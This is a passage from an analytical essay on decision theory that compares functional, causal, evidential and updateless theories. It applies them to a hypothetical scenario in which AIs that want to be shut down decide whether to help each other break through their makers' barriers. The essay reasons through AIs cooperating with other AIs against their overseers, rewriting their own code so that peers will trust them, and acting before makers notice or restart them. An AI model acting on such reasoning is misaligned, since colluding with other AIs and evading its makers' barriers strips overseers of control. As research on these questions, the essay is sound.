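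MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours would show none, and none wherever ours would show one. If the minus sign marks negative numbers there too, the two calculators are computing different things, but if it marks positive numbers, they are computing the same thing in different notation. MacAskill thinks only our interpretation settles which it is. If so, whether B runs the same procedure as A also depends on how someone interprets their outputs.

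He also argues that FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of taking one box was a large part of the motivation for the theory. A predictor can do better than chance just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, without running anyone's decision procedure. This is awkward for FDT because the Newcomb problems that could be staged today would use predictors of this kind. The predictors in Neal's realistic scenarios use only present-day technology and exploit statistical patterns in how people choose.

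The decision theorist Abram Demski, who defends theories of this family, replied in the comments on MacAskill's post. He was broadly sympathetic to the worry about Scots, but suggested that a good theory might allow for partial dependence. In his example, 10% of Scots take two boxes because they all read a certain fairy tale as children. If one of them had decided differently, perhaps we should imagine that the whole 10% would have too, while the other Scots chose as before. On this view, A would have to ask how much of what led to its choice also influenced B's.

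MacAskill's remaining worry about dependence is that FDT must switch its advice abruptly somewhere between a simple physical cause and a predictor. Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility has points at which a tiny change alters which act is best. His reply works if dependence comes in degrees. The value of helping would then rise smoothly from −0.1 to 0.2 as B came to resemble A, passing zero when the link between them reached 1/3. But if dependence is all or nothing, some trivial difference between the two AIs would drop the value of helping from 0.2 to −0.1, which is the kind of jump MacAskill finds implausible.

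Demski concedes that specifying these suppositions is so difficult that it would seem damning if another approach could avoid the problem, but he thinks none can. A causal decision theorist who thinks mathematics governs the physical world will also have to make sense of impossible suppositions eventually, and so will an evidentialist whose acts can be proved in advance.

### Attempts to make the theory precise

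*Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post, proposes a procedure for building the graph. The agent starts with an intuitive guess about which mathematical facts, including facts about what its own procedure outputs, lead to which others. It then checks the guess against its probabilities, much as statisticians infer causes from patterns of correlation. This fails when the agent already knows the facts, because certainties are not correlated with anything. To avoid this problem, the agent could go back to an earlier state of knowledge, or it could count two facts as connected if their shortest proofs share parts.

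The second remedy is promising for near-copies. If B is a retrained version of A, a proof of what A will do should make it much easier to prove what B will do, even though they compute different functions. But a commenter pointed out that proving one fact can never make another harder to prove, so the measure seems to miss cases where B tends to do the opposite of A. The remedy also starts from an intuitive guess, which a proper formalization would eliminate, according to the post.

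It also identifies a choice that affects whether FDT supports helping. When an agent supposes that its procedure had a different output, it can either cut the connections leading into the procedure or leave them in place. Leaving them in place makes its reasoning closer to EDT and, according to the post, makes it more likely to cooperate with loosely similar agents, as in evidential cooperation in large worlds. But this version of FDT also recommends paying up in a mathematical version of the termite case. Cutting the connections avoids the payment but weakens the case for helping AIs that are only roughly alike, so FDT might not deliver both of the results its proponents wanted.

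Other recent formal work avoids the problem by assuming a known link. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests learning agents built for situations where they cannot trust any single set of probabilities, and one of its experiments is a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent picks a probability p of taking one box. A predictor of accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Moving from never taking one box to always taking it therefore raises the chance of a favorable prediction by 2α − 1, which corresponds to Δ in the two-AI example. The agent found the best policy throughout because its model of the world already included how the prediction depended on its policy, whereas A has no such model of B.

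*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a more evidential approach. Its agents treat themselves as part of the world they predict, so they have beliefs about how their own behavior correlates with that of others, and each chooses the policy that is best by its own beliefs. This allows for degrees of similarity without requiring the agents to suppose anything impossible. However, the agents no longer distinguish shared procedures from shared quirks, which was FDT's main advantage over EDT.

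### Whether following FDT pays

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by its results. They say they know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. A problem is fair, roughly, if the outcome depends on what an agent does, or would do, and not on which theory it follows. In the two-AI example, AIs that follow FDT and face exact copies would do as well as those that follow EDT.

Schwarz accepts that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would rather ask which theory does better in a given decision problem, however the agent came to face it. By that measure CDT usually does better, and here A gets 0.1 more by not helping, whatever B does.

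He also gives a case where he thinks FDT does badly by any measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist in misery than not at all, so under FDT he has children. A commenter replied that following FDT at least makes it more likely that he exists. Schwarz still saw no meaningful statistical sense in which such people do better than those who follow CDT.

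MacAskill's most vivid case has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. She would not have put it there if she had predicted that you would take the left. You can see the bomb, and nobody else is left in the universe. Under FDT you should take the left-hand box, since agents whose procedure outputs "left" almost never find a bomb in it. MacAskill finds this absurd. Demski compares his complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and decides that the bet was foolish. Which of them is right matters more for an AI that already knows it can shut itself down than for A, which has not yet learned anything about what B will do.

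The disagreement about results is hard to settle partly because, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit, they have no general way to compare theories. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) proposes imagining that each theory is imposed on a whole population, perhaps through education, and measuring how people fare. Under certain assumptions, the winner is a new theory of Sjölander's, in which agents choose the act that would get them the most according to their own subjective model. Schwarz would probably not accept this test as neutral, because he thinks population-wide success proves little.

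Both critics think we can get much of what makes FDT attractive without adopting it. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. Helping would then be the better choice for A whatever B did, but A would no longer be self-interested. MacAskill would apply causal reasoning to characters as well as to acts. He argues that even though defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act, it is right to be a cooperative person if you will face such dilemmas again or if others can tell what you are like. Neither condition holds for A and B, who decide once and cannot observe each other, so on MacAskill's view A has no reason to help.

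## The causal case: helping others does not bring about one's own shutdown

MacAskill's verdict on A is the usual one under causal decision theory (CDT). *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) argues against CDT but calls it probably the most popular version of expected utility theory.

### What A's choice can change

If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you should be more confident that it will land heads next time, even though the first toss does not affect the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain why causal decision theorists don't calculate expected utility from the probability of a state given an act. That probability mixes what the act would cause with what the act is only evidence of.

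The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested a remedy in a letter to Lewis in 1972. The agent should use the probability that a state would obtain if it performed the act. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built a theory on this idea, in which a rational person weighing an act asks what would happen if they performed it. Some questions of this kind may have no definite answer, such as whether a coin would land heads if you tossed it. Lewis's own version, from 1981, does without them:

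U(act) = Σ P(K) × u(act, K)

Each K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. The agent may not know which K is true, but its actions cannot change which one is. The formula therefore uses the unconditional probability of K, whereas the evidential formula uses the probability of K given the act.

In the two-AI example there are two such accounts. In one, B helps whatever A does, and in the other, B does not help whatever A does. Let h be A's probability for the first. Helping is then worth

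0.7 × h + 0.4 × (1 − h) = 0.4 + 0.3 × h,

and not helping is worth

0.8 × h + 0.5 × (1 − h) = 0.5 + 0.3 × h.

Not helping is better by 0.1 for every value of h.

A can reach this conclusion while taking its resemblance to B into account. As A becomes surer that it will not help, it should lower h, perhaps almost to zero if B is an exact copy. It then expects a 0.5 chance of shutdown and knows that two AIs that helped each other would each have had a 0.7 chance. But it has no reason to regret its choice, because helping an AI that doesn't help back would have left it with a 0.4 chance. If A had been leaning toward helping, it would have expected B to help too, and would have seen that not helping would raise its own chance from 0.7 to 0.8.

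A certain link between the two AIs gives A no more influence over the other than an uncertain one. If A helps a perfect copy, it is certain to have a 0.7 chance, but it would have had 0.8 if it had not helped. One might object that 0.7 and 0.5 are the only possible results with a perfect copy, so A is choosing between those two. Howard Sobel, a defender of CDT, rejected the same objection about a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem.

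The encyclopedia also reports Nielsen's 2024 result that only CDT respects the value of information. In the two-AI example, free news about B can't make A worse off by CDT's standard, since A will do the same thing anyway. Under EDT, the news could take away A's reason to help, as with Oesterheld's postal worker.

### The causalist's answer to "why aren't you rich?"

In the earlier comparison, about 700 of the thousand AIs that followed EDT got shut down, against about 500 of the thousand that followed CDT. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replied to this kind of objection to CDT. He argued that people who take both boxes never had a choice about the million, because there was no million when they chose. He wrote that the riches "were reserved for the irrational." He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone predicts behavior well and rewards predicted irrationality richly, the irrational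 will be rich. He preferred "pre-rewarded," since the irrational choice does not bring about the reward.

The reply here is that the two groups of AIs had different partners. Every AI in the EDT group had a partner that helped, and every AI in the CDT group had one that did not. If a CDT agent had traded places with an EDT agent, the CDT agent would have had a 0.8 chance of shutdown, better than any AI in either group had, and the EDT agent would have had a 0.4 chance.

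Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the argument as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Their predictor is right 90% of the time, so Erica can expect $900,000 on average and Chloe $101,000. Chloe complains that Erica had more money in front of her. She reminds Erica of an earlier game with two transparent boxes, in which Fred saw a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, and took only the million. Erica, who found one of her own boxes empty in that game, agrees that Fred was wrong to leave the thousand, even though he ended up richer than she did. Like Ahmed in the baseball case, she compares only people who have the same evidence, so she compares herself with Chloe but not with Fred.

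Chloe then proposes comparing both options over the same series of cases. If A does not help its copy, it should expect the copy never to help in a long series of such cases. In that series, A gets 0.5 by not helping and would get 0.4 by helping. If A does help, it should expect a series in which the copy always helps, where A would get 0.8 by not helping and gets 0.7 by helping. Erica would compare the 0.7 from the second series with the 0.5 from the first, which to a causalist means crediting A's choice with the benefit of the copy's help.

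An evidentialist will find Chloe's comparison strange, because it gives weight to combinations of choices that hardly ever occur. Lewis explained why he could not break the deadlock. He wanted to show that even one-boxers must admit that a predictor could make irrational people rich. He tried to describe a predictor who leaves a million if and only if she expects the subject to choose irrationally by the evidentialist's own standard. But if she announces this convincingly, that choice becomes the best news the subject could have, which makes it rational by that standard, so the story contradicts itself. Evidentialists can therefore deny that a predictor ever richly rewards irrational choices, except when the reward is a surprise, and Lewis conceded that people who take both boxes are not surprised.

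Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, also holds that the argument from riches does not settle the dispute. The comparison doesn't always favor EDT, either. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, describes a case with a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and adds that for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other.

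Lewis's reply applies less well to the two AIs than to Newcomb's boxes, because no predictor set the riches aside. Each CDT agent does worse because another CDT agent refused to help it. Each refusal raises the refusing AI's chance of shutdown by 0.1 and lowers its partner's by 0.3, so a thousand refusals reduce the number of shutdowns by about 200, from 700 to 500. The refusals cause these losses, so a causalist who designed the AIs and wanted as many of them as possible to shut down would make them help. The causalist can still fairly defend the theory by blaming the goal each AI was given, which counts only its own shutdown. But a causalist who says this concedes that a group of self-interested CDT agents will do badly at what every one of them wants.

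### A buyer who volunteers to lose money

In these cases CDT agents only miss out on a gain. Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for a case in which a CDT agent accepts a loss it could have avoided by walking away. Newcomb's problem is not such a case, since a CDT agent may realize that the opaque box will be empty and so wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play.

In the "Adversarial Offer," a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he takes therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, and he loses 25 cents on average. If he follows EDT, he buys nothing. If he follows CDT, he reasons that the contents are already fixed and that at least one box contains $3, because she can't have predicted that he would take both. The probabilities he gives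 to each box containing $3 must then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. He expects that box to be worth at least $1.50, so he buys it for $1.

A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit himself to refusing the boxes on Tuesday. He predicts that he will buy and expects to lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call an arrangement that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and some of the best-known arguments for maximizing expected utility rest on the claim that a rational agent would never accept one.

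The seller only needs to predict the buyer slightly better than chance, which weakens an objection CDT's defenders might raise, that no one could predict a CDT agent well enough. If she is right 60% of the time, she can still profit by putting between $2 and $2.50 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. AI systems are especially vulnerable because a seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

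In a 2021 blog post, *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that the buyer wrongly relies on the beliefs he held before he began to deliberate. Once the buyer knows which box he is about to take, he should expect it to be empty and the other one to be full. In another post, Schwarz writes that he knows of nobody who has defended a version of CDT that ignores this, and suggests calling such a version "strawman CDT." The philosopher James Joyce similarly holds that an agent must consider all the available evidence about what its acts are likely to cause.

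On Schwarz's version of CDT, the buyer can't rationally settle on either box, or on buying nothing, and should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than one who follows EDT. If the seller can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, though he could understand someone who said that rationality does not determine what to do.

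Yudkowsky and Soares think that this kind of indecision creates its own problem. In their version of an old story, Carl must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a cost equal to $1,000, and Death will probably be waiting in whichever city he picks. Joyce's procedure leaves Carl 50.05% confident that he will stay, the point at which both cities look equally good. They then offer him, for $1, a truly random coin that would give him a real 50% chance of escaping. He declines because he calculates that he already has about that chance. Declining seems clearly mistaken if Death can predict how Carl's indecision will end.

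The 20 cents paid on Monday raise a separate issue, since it is not unusual for a decision theory's recommendations to conflict over time. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit itself to one box before the predictor examines it, but would take both afterward. If the boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would likewise commit itself to one box before looking, but take both after. Gerard Rothfus, in *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, notes that on the assumptions behind these charges, any theory that satisfies two attractive principles has the same problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the CDT agent loses its influence over the prediction and the EDT agent learns what is in the boxes, whereas no such change happens between Monday and Tuesday.

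Schwarz is more troubled by a case of Gallow's. You take one of three boxes arranged in a cycle and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one. A predictor has put $0 in the box she expects you to end up with, $100 in the one after it and −$100 in the one before. If you are about to exchange your box, it probably contains −$100 and the next one $0. If you are about to keep it, it probably contains $0 and the next one $100. Either way, CDT recommends paying $60 to gain $100, and agents who pay end up $60 poorer on average than those who follow EDT and keep their box. Schwarz replies that the predictor has treated the two kinds of agent differently, as in Newcomb's problem. In *Escaping the Cycle* (2022), Gallow himself urges caution about drawing conclusions from the case.

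Oesterheld and Conitzer call their first scenario a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that A should help B. The buyer gets into trouble because none of his options is best whatever the seller predicted, whereas A does have an option that is best in every case, which is not to help. Two of the repairs they discuss would leave that choice unchanged. The first requires that an option still look best once the agent knows it will choose it, and not helping meets this requirement. The second has the agent consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. The buyer would then buy neither box, but A would still not help, because its worst case is 0.4 if it helps and 0.5 if it doesn't. Only a more radical repair, in which the agent follows the policy it would have committed itself to earlier, might lead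 A to help.

### When a causal reasoner would help

This argument assumes that A's help has no effect on B's choice. If A's help does affect B's choice, a CDT agent counts that effect in full. Let e be the increase in the chance of B helping that A's help would cause. Helping is then better than not helping by 0.3 × e − 0.1, so A should help if e is above 1/3. EDT has the same threshold, but applies it to how strongly A's help is evidence that B will help, whether or not A influences B.

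AIs that expect to deal with one another again can have this kind of influence. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* uses a result from game theory to argue that one should take a single box if the problem will recur indefinitely and both boxes if it comes up only once. But AIs that want to be shut down are poorly placed to trade favors, because a favor that succeeds shuts down the AI that would have returned it. If A helps and B does not, B has a 0.8 chance of shutdown. Suppose B always returns favors, but only after its own attempt at shutdown. It will still be running in only 20% of cases, which is below the threshold of 1/3, so A should not help. For helping to be worthwhile, B would have to return the favor before making its attempt. In Conitzer's scenario the AI helps as its last act, so there is no later round in which anyone could return the favor.

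Reputation can give A a causal reason to help B. If other AIs are watching and will help only those that have helped someone, helping B can benefit A even after B is gone. Technology might also give A a reason to help. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a forum post, describes collective action problems among advanced AIs as ones where the AIs agree on an outcome they would all prefer and need only the technology to bring it about. An example would be a program that releases both AIs' help if both sign up and neither's if only one does. If A gets 0.7 when both sign and 0.5 otherwise, a CDT agent in A's position will sign as long as it gives B any chance of signing.

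B might also simulate A, and help only if the simulated A helps. If B has already run the simulation, the real A cannot change the result. But A may not be able to tell whether it is the real A or the simulation. Let s be its probability that it is the simulation. Helping gains 0.3 if A is the simulation, because it causes B to help the real A, and loses 0.1 if A is real. A should therefore help if 0.3 × s is greater than 0.1 × (1 − s), which holds when s is above 1/4. If s is 1/2, the expected gain from helping is 0.1. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines more generally whether changing a causal reasoner's beliefs about its own place in the world can justify the policy that would have looked best in advance.

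This argument works only if the simulation cares about what happens to the real A. If A's goal is in the first person, the simulation wants only its own shutdown. A first-person goal therefore removes a CDT agent's reason to help when it might be a simulation, but it strengthens the FDT argument for helping by making it easier for the agent to treat B as a copy.

A CDT agent would also help other AIs, even ones unlike itself, if it valued their shutdown enough. If A counts B's shutdown as worth w times its own, helping adds 0.3 × w to what A values and subtracts 0.1, so A should help if w is above 1/3. If A's goal was meant to be self-regarding, valuing B's shutdown would have to come from a mistake in training or from the sort of emergent concern for other AIs that Conitzer mentions separately.

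### Rewriting the decision procedure

An AI may be able to change how it makes decisions. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a causal decision theorist would overwrite its source code so that it would not follow CDT in Newcomb's problem, but would take both boxes if it faced the problem without having done so. Some causalists take a similar view of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a way of reconciling the two sides, on which a rational person should cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational. This is because the disposition causes a favorable prediction, while the act comes after the prediction and only loses the person a thousand dollars.

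Suppose A learns that B will inspect its code tomorrow and will help if, and only if, the code would make A help. If A leaves its code alone, each will have a 0.5 chance of shutdown. If A rewrites its code today so that it will help B, each will have a 0.7 chance. Rewriting causes this increase, so CDT recommends it, and A should be willing to give up almost 0.2 in probability of shutdown to make the change. A would restore its old code after the inspection if it could, so the rewrite works only if A can't undo it before the time comes to help.

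A has no causal reason to adopt a procedure that helps B if B's behavior does not depend on that change. Suppose that A and B are copies made last week, that neither can inspect the other, and that both gain the ability to rewrite themselves today. B's choice comes from the software they shared last week and from B's own reasoning since, and nothing A does today affects either. A procedure that helped B would leave A 0.1 worse off and bring it no benefit. B, reasoning in the same way, presumably rewrites itself as A does, so the two remain just as alike but still don't help each other. But if A makes a copy of itself tomorrow, the copy will inherit whatever procedure A adopts today, so A has a causal reason to adopt one that helps its later copies.

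If A and B can read each other's code, even old copies can arrange to cooperate. A could adopt the rule "help any AI that runs exactly this rule" and let B read it before B chooses its own rule. B would then have a 0.7 chance of shutdown if it adopted the same rule and a 0.5 chance if it did not. A risks little, because the rule never leads it to help an AI that won't help back.

Training an AI to reason causally, if that is possible, would therefore not guarantee that it never helped other AIs. Which ones it helped could depend on when it first became able to rewrite itself, since it would cooperate only with copies made afterward. Oesterheld and Conitzer find a similar oddity in the fix of having an agent follow its earlier commitments. If a predictor examines such an agent on Friday, whether the agent takes one box on Saturday can depend on whether it had a trivial decision to make on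 Thursday, such as whether to eat a peppermint.

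## When the AI can already shut itself down

In Conitzer's scenario, unlike the two-AI example, the AI considering whether to help others has already found a way to shut itself down. This matters because evidence that other AIs will help is good news for an AI only if it might need help, and it doesn't need help if it is certain it can shut itself down.

For such an AI, the news value of not helping is 1, and nothing it could learn about the others would raise it, even if they are exact copies. So an AI that follows EDT and takes into account everything it has observed has no reason to help at the moment when Conitzer imagines it helping. CDT gives it no reason either. Any case for helping must rest on the AI's earlier uncertainty about whether it would be able to shut itself down, or on remaining doubt that its attempt will work.

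### The able-or-unable example

Suppose that A and B each independently have a 0.5 chance of being able to shut themselves down. An able AI that tries to do so immediately is certain to succeed. If it helps the other AI first, its chance drops to 0.98, perhaps because its makers might notice and step in. An unable AI has a 0.6 chance of being shut down if the other AI is able and helps, and otherwise no chance. Conitzer gives no figures, so these numbers are invented, and the calculations here and below are illustrations, not his results.

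If both AIs follow the policy "help if able," each has a chance of

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.64

before it knows whether it is able. If both follow the policy "never help," each has a 0.5 chance. Two copies that don't yet know their abilities would therefore both prefer "help if able."

Now A discovers that it can shut itself down. Its chance of shutdown is 0.98 if it helps and 1 if it doesn't. The extra 0.15 that made the policy of helping attractive came entirely from the possibility that A would be unable to shut itself down and B would help it, and A has ruled that out. If A updates on this discovery, it won't help. B, reasoning in the same way, won't help either, so each AI's chance of shutdown beforehand was only 0.5.

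The example assumes that the AIs reason alike but differ in what they can do. This may be optimistic, since AIs built in the same way probably have similar abilities. If A and B were always both able or both unable, neither could ever rescue the other, and "help if able" would give each only a 0.49 chance of being shut down. But the policy is better than never helping as long as B has more than a 1 in 30 chance of being able when A is not. Two identical AIs behind different barriers could easily meet that condition.

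### Following the policy that looked best beforehand

Some philosophers and AI researchers think an agent in A's position should help anyway. They favor updateless choice, which means following the policy that looked best before the agent made its observation.

A standard argument for this uses a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left to die would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, she gains nothing by paying, so both CDT and EDT tell her to keep the money. But if she can foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her behind. If the driver is equally accurate about honest and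 dishonest promises, agents who would refuse to pay lose $990,000 on average, and agents who would pay lose about $11,000.

The hitchhiker reached the city partly because she was willing to pay, whereas A's willingness to help has nothing to do with whether it can. Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced on the forum LessWrong, is a closer match. A reliable predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money. Oesterheld calculates that a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average before the flip, but you now know that you will not get the $10,000. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed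 in 2009, recommends paying.

When A discovers that it can shut itself down, it is in the position you are in when the coin lands tails. The 0.02 it would give up by helping corresponds to the $100, and the rescue it would have wanted if it had been unable to shut itself down corresponds to the $10,000. A has only its resemblance to B in place of Omega's prediction, but that resemblance need not be close. Before A knows whether it can shut itself down, it loses 0.01 on average from a policy of helping and gains up to 0.15, so by the same kind of threshold rule as before, a link stronger than 1/15 is enough.

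Oesterheld defends updateless choice by appealing to commitments. He thinks that if you can commit to paying before you learn how the coin landed, you should, even if it has already landed. Committing separately for every such problem would be tedious, so it would be simpler to adopt a general rule of doing whatever you would have committed to before you learned the outcome.

An updateless agent still acts on what it learns. In Oesterheld's example, you bite into an apple that tastes foul, and you throw it away because you would have planned in advance to throw away a foul apple and eat a good one. Similarly, an updateless A still has to find out whether it is able, because its policy is to help only if it is. But it doesn't use the discovery as a reason to drop the policy.

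This defense fits Conitzer's AI badly if the AI first thinks about the question after it has broken through its barriers, because it never committed itself to anything. Oesterheld answers that an agent that had reasoned correctly all along would have become updateless earlier. He mentions other justifications that don't depend on commitments, but calls them "more complicated, non-obvious and not well-established." So two AIs that both started out following EDT might act differently at the switch if only one had worked through the problem while it was still behind the barrier. That AI could have bound itself to help, while the other would shut itself down.

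### The top of the ladder

In Oesterheld's "donation ladder" game, each player in a line can either give the next player $5 or keep $2. The player at the top can give but has nobody to receive from, and is in much the same position as an AI that can already shut itself down.

If ten players don't know their positions and all choose alike, each can expect $4.50 from giving, since nine of them receive $5, but only $2 from keeping the money. Once they know their positions, the top player keeps her $2, and the refusals may spread all the way down. Oesterheld notes that a player in position 42 refuses only because he has thought about what the 41 players ahead of him will do. He might do better not to think through all 41 choices, and to reason instead that the player just above him is in nearly the same situation. People might be able to do that, but a failsafe meant for an AI with broad human-level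 reasoning can't rely on the AI to overlook the first player.

If all the players are updateless from the start, they keep giving even when they know their positions. The top player then gets nothing instead of $2, much as an updateless A gives up 0.02.

The able AI's case is also harder in one way. The top player on the ladder would give if she didn't know she was at the top, because she would probably have someone above her. Not knowing its place gives an AI that is sure of its own shutdown no such reason to help, because it has nothing to gain from stronger AIs, however many are willing to help it.

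The AIs could also differ in ability by degrees, with the most capable needing no help, the second needing help only from the most capable, and so on. If they all knew this order and updated on it, the most capable AI would help nobody. The second could then expect no help, so it would have nothing to gain by helping the third. Any help would have to start with an AI that was updateless or still unsure of its own success.

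### Which version of FDT would help

*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalization of Dai's updateless decision theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's earlier "timeless" decision theory. This ancestry matters for the able AI because, in the FDT formula that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an observation changes which output of its procedure the agent evaluates but not the probabilities it uses in the rest of the calculation.

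They show how this works with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who follows FDT and sees two full boxes compares the expected payoffs of the outputs her decision procedure could give in that situation. If the output were "take one," she would expect about $990,000, because the predictor is right 99% of the time. If it were "take both," she would expect about $11,000, because she would probably have seen an empty box. So she leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million.

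A does the same with the observation "I am able." A's chance is 0.64 if its procedure outputs "help" on that observation and 0.5 if it outputs "don't help," so under this formula an able AI helps an exact copy.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, which specify what to do for every observation the agent might make. They say this matters only in some multi-agent problems. It doesn't matter here, because an unable AI has nothing to choose, so a policy only has to specify what to do if able. It would matter if two able copies saw different numbers, 1 and 2, and the unable AI needed only one of them to help. An agent that chooses policies could settle on "help if your number is 1", while an agent that considers only its output for the number it sees would have to guess what the procedure outputs for the other number.

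FDT recommends helping because, in both versions, it does not update on what the agent observes. Yudkowsky and Soares are not entirely consistent about this. Their expression for the expected value in the transparent-box problem conditions on seeing the full box, but their calculation still allows the box to be empty. If they had taken the full box as given, taking both boxes would have come out $1,000 ahead. Similarly, if A took its own ability to shut itself down as given, it would compare 0.98 with 1 and not help. Conitzer's suggestion that FDT "may well" favor helping is therefore right about an AI that can already shut itself down only if FDT is updateless, as Yudkowsky and Soares evidently intend.

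### Paying for a benefit one cannot receive

The obvious objection is that A would be giving something up for a benefit it knows it will never get. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent certain of its situation and of what each option will bring should take the option that brings the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and he gives the case of the bomb in the left-hand box as an example of FDT violating it. The principle doesn't quite cover A's case, because an AI that helps can't be certain how its own attempt will end. But MacAskill says that similar principles could cover near-certainty, and A knows that not helping guarantees it everything it wants.

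Yudkowsky and Soares give three replies to this objection as it applies to the transparent boxes. First, an agent that would have committed itself to an act in advance should be willing to perform it without the commitment. Second, new information should never leave a rational agent expecting to do worse, but an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes. Third, and most importantly, agents who leave the $1,000 end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust the intuition behind the objection, because many people who would take both transparent boxes would pay the driver in the city, although the two problems have the same structure.

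The point about information applies well here. In the able-or-unable example, two EDT copies would each give up almost 0.14 to have the policy "help if able" fixed before they learned what they could do. It is strange for a rational agent to want so badly to have its policy fixed before it learns something true and relevant.

The point about results applies less well here. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay is usually still in the desert, so she seldom benefits from refusing. But A is equally likely to be able to shut itself down whether it would refuse or agree to help. Half of all refusers are able to, so they shut themselves down and lose nothing, and only those that are unable end up worse off. An updateless AI will consider that it might have been one of them. But if it cares only about its own shutdown, which is now assured, it is hard to see how helping would bring about anything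 it still wants. The objection seems considerably stronger here than it is against paying the driver.

### When the AI has doubts

EDT can recommend helping even after updating if the AI isn't certain that its attempt will work. Suppose A is able, meaning it can reach the switch, but its attempt has a 0.1 chance of failing, in which case A needs a rescue. B has a 0.5 chance of being able, and its help has a 0.6 chance of succeeding, so a B that helps whenever it is able would then have a 0.3 chance of rescuing A. Suppose also that helping lowers A's final chance of shutdown by 0.02.

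B's willingness to help then adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to A's chance of being shut down. Δ is how much more likely an able B is to help if A helps than if A doesn't. Under EDT, helping is better if 0.03 × Δ is greater than 0.02, so Δ must be above 2/3. With an exact copy, A's chance is 0.91 if it helps and 0.90 if it doesn't. Under CDT, A still wouldn't help.

| Chance that A's own attempt fails | Value to A of B's willingness to help | Link needed for A to help |
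|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No link is enough |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | No link is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 2/15 |

With these figures, A has a reason to help only if its own shutdown attempt has more than about a 7% chance of failing. Similar abilities strengthen the case for helping here, although they weakened the case for a policy of helping. If B is certain to be able to help whenever A is, a willing B rescues A with probability 0.6, and the required link falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

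An EDT agent with an exact copy should still help before it tries the switch, though the gain is less than one percentage point. A could instead try the switch first and help others only if it is still running afterward. That would save the 0.02 whenever the attempt succeeded, but an AI that reasons like A will probably do the same, and then nine times in ten it will be shut down before it has helped anyone. If both copies wait, A's chance of being shut down is at most 0.903, compared with 0.91 if both help first.

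Conitzer's paper suggests that an AI might wonder whether pressing the button really turns it off, or whether the whole setup is a simulation. It might also expect people to turn it back on. Conitzer worries that after an AI shut itself down, its makers might restart it behind a stronger barrier because they still wanted the work done. If the AI's goal is to stay off, a restart is the kind of failure after which it would most need help from others. Even with a perfect switch, a 0.2 chance of such a restart would put A in the fourth row of the table, if B could rescue it as easily as before.

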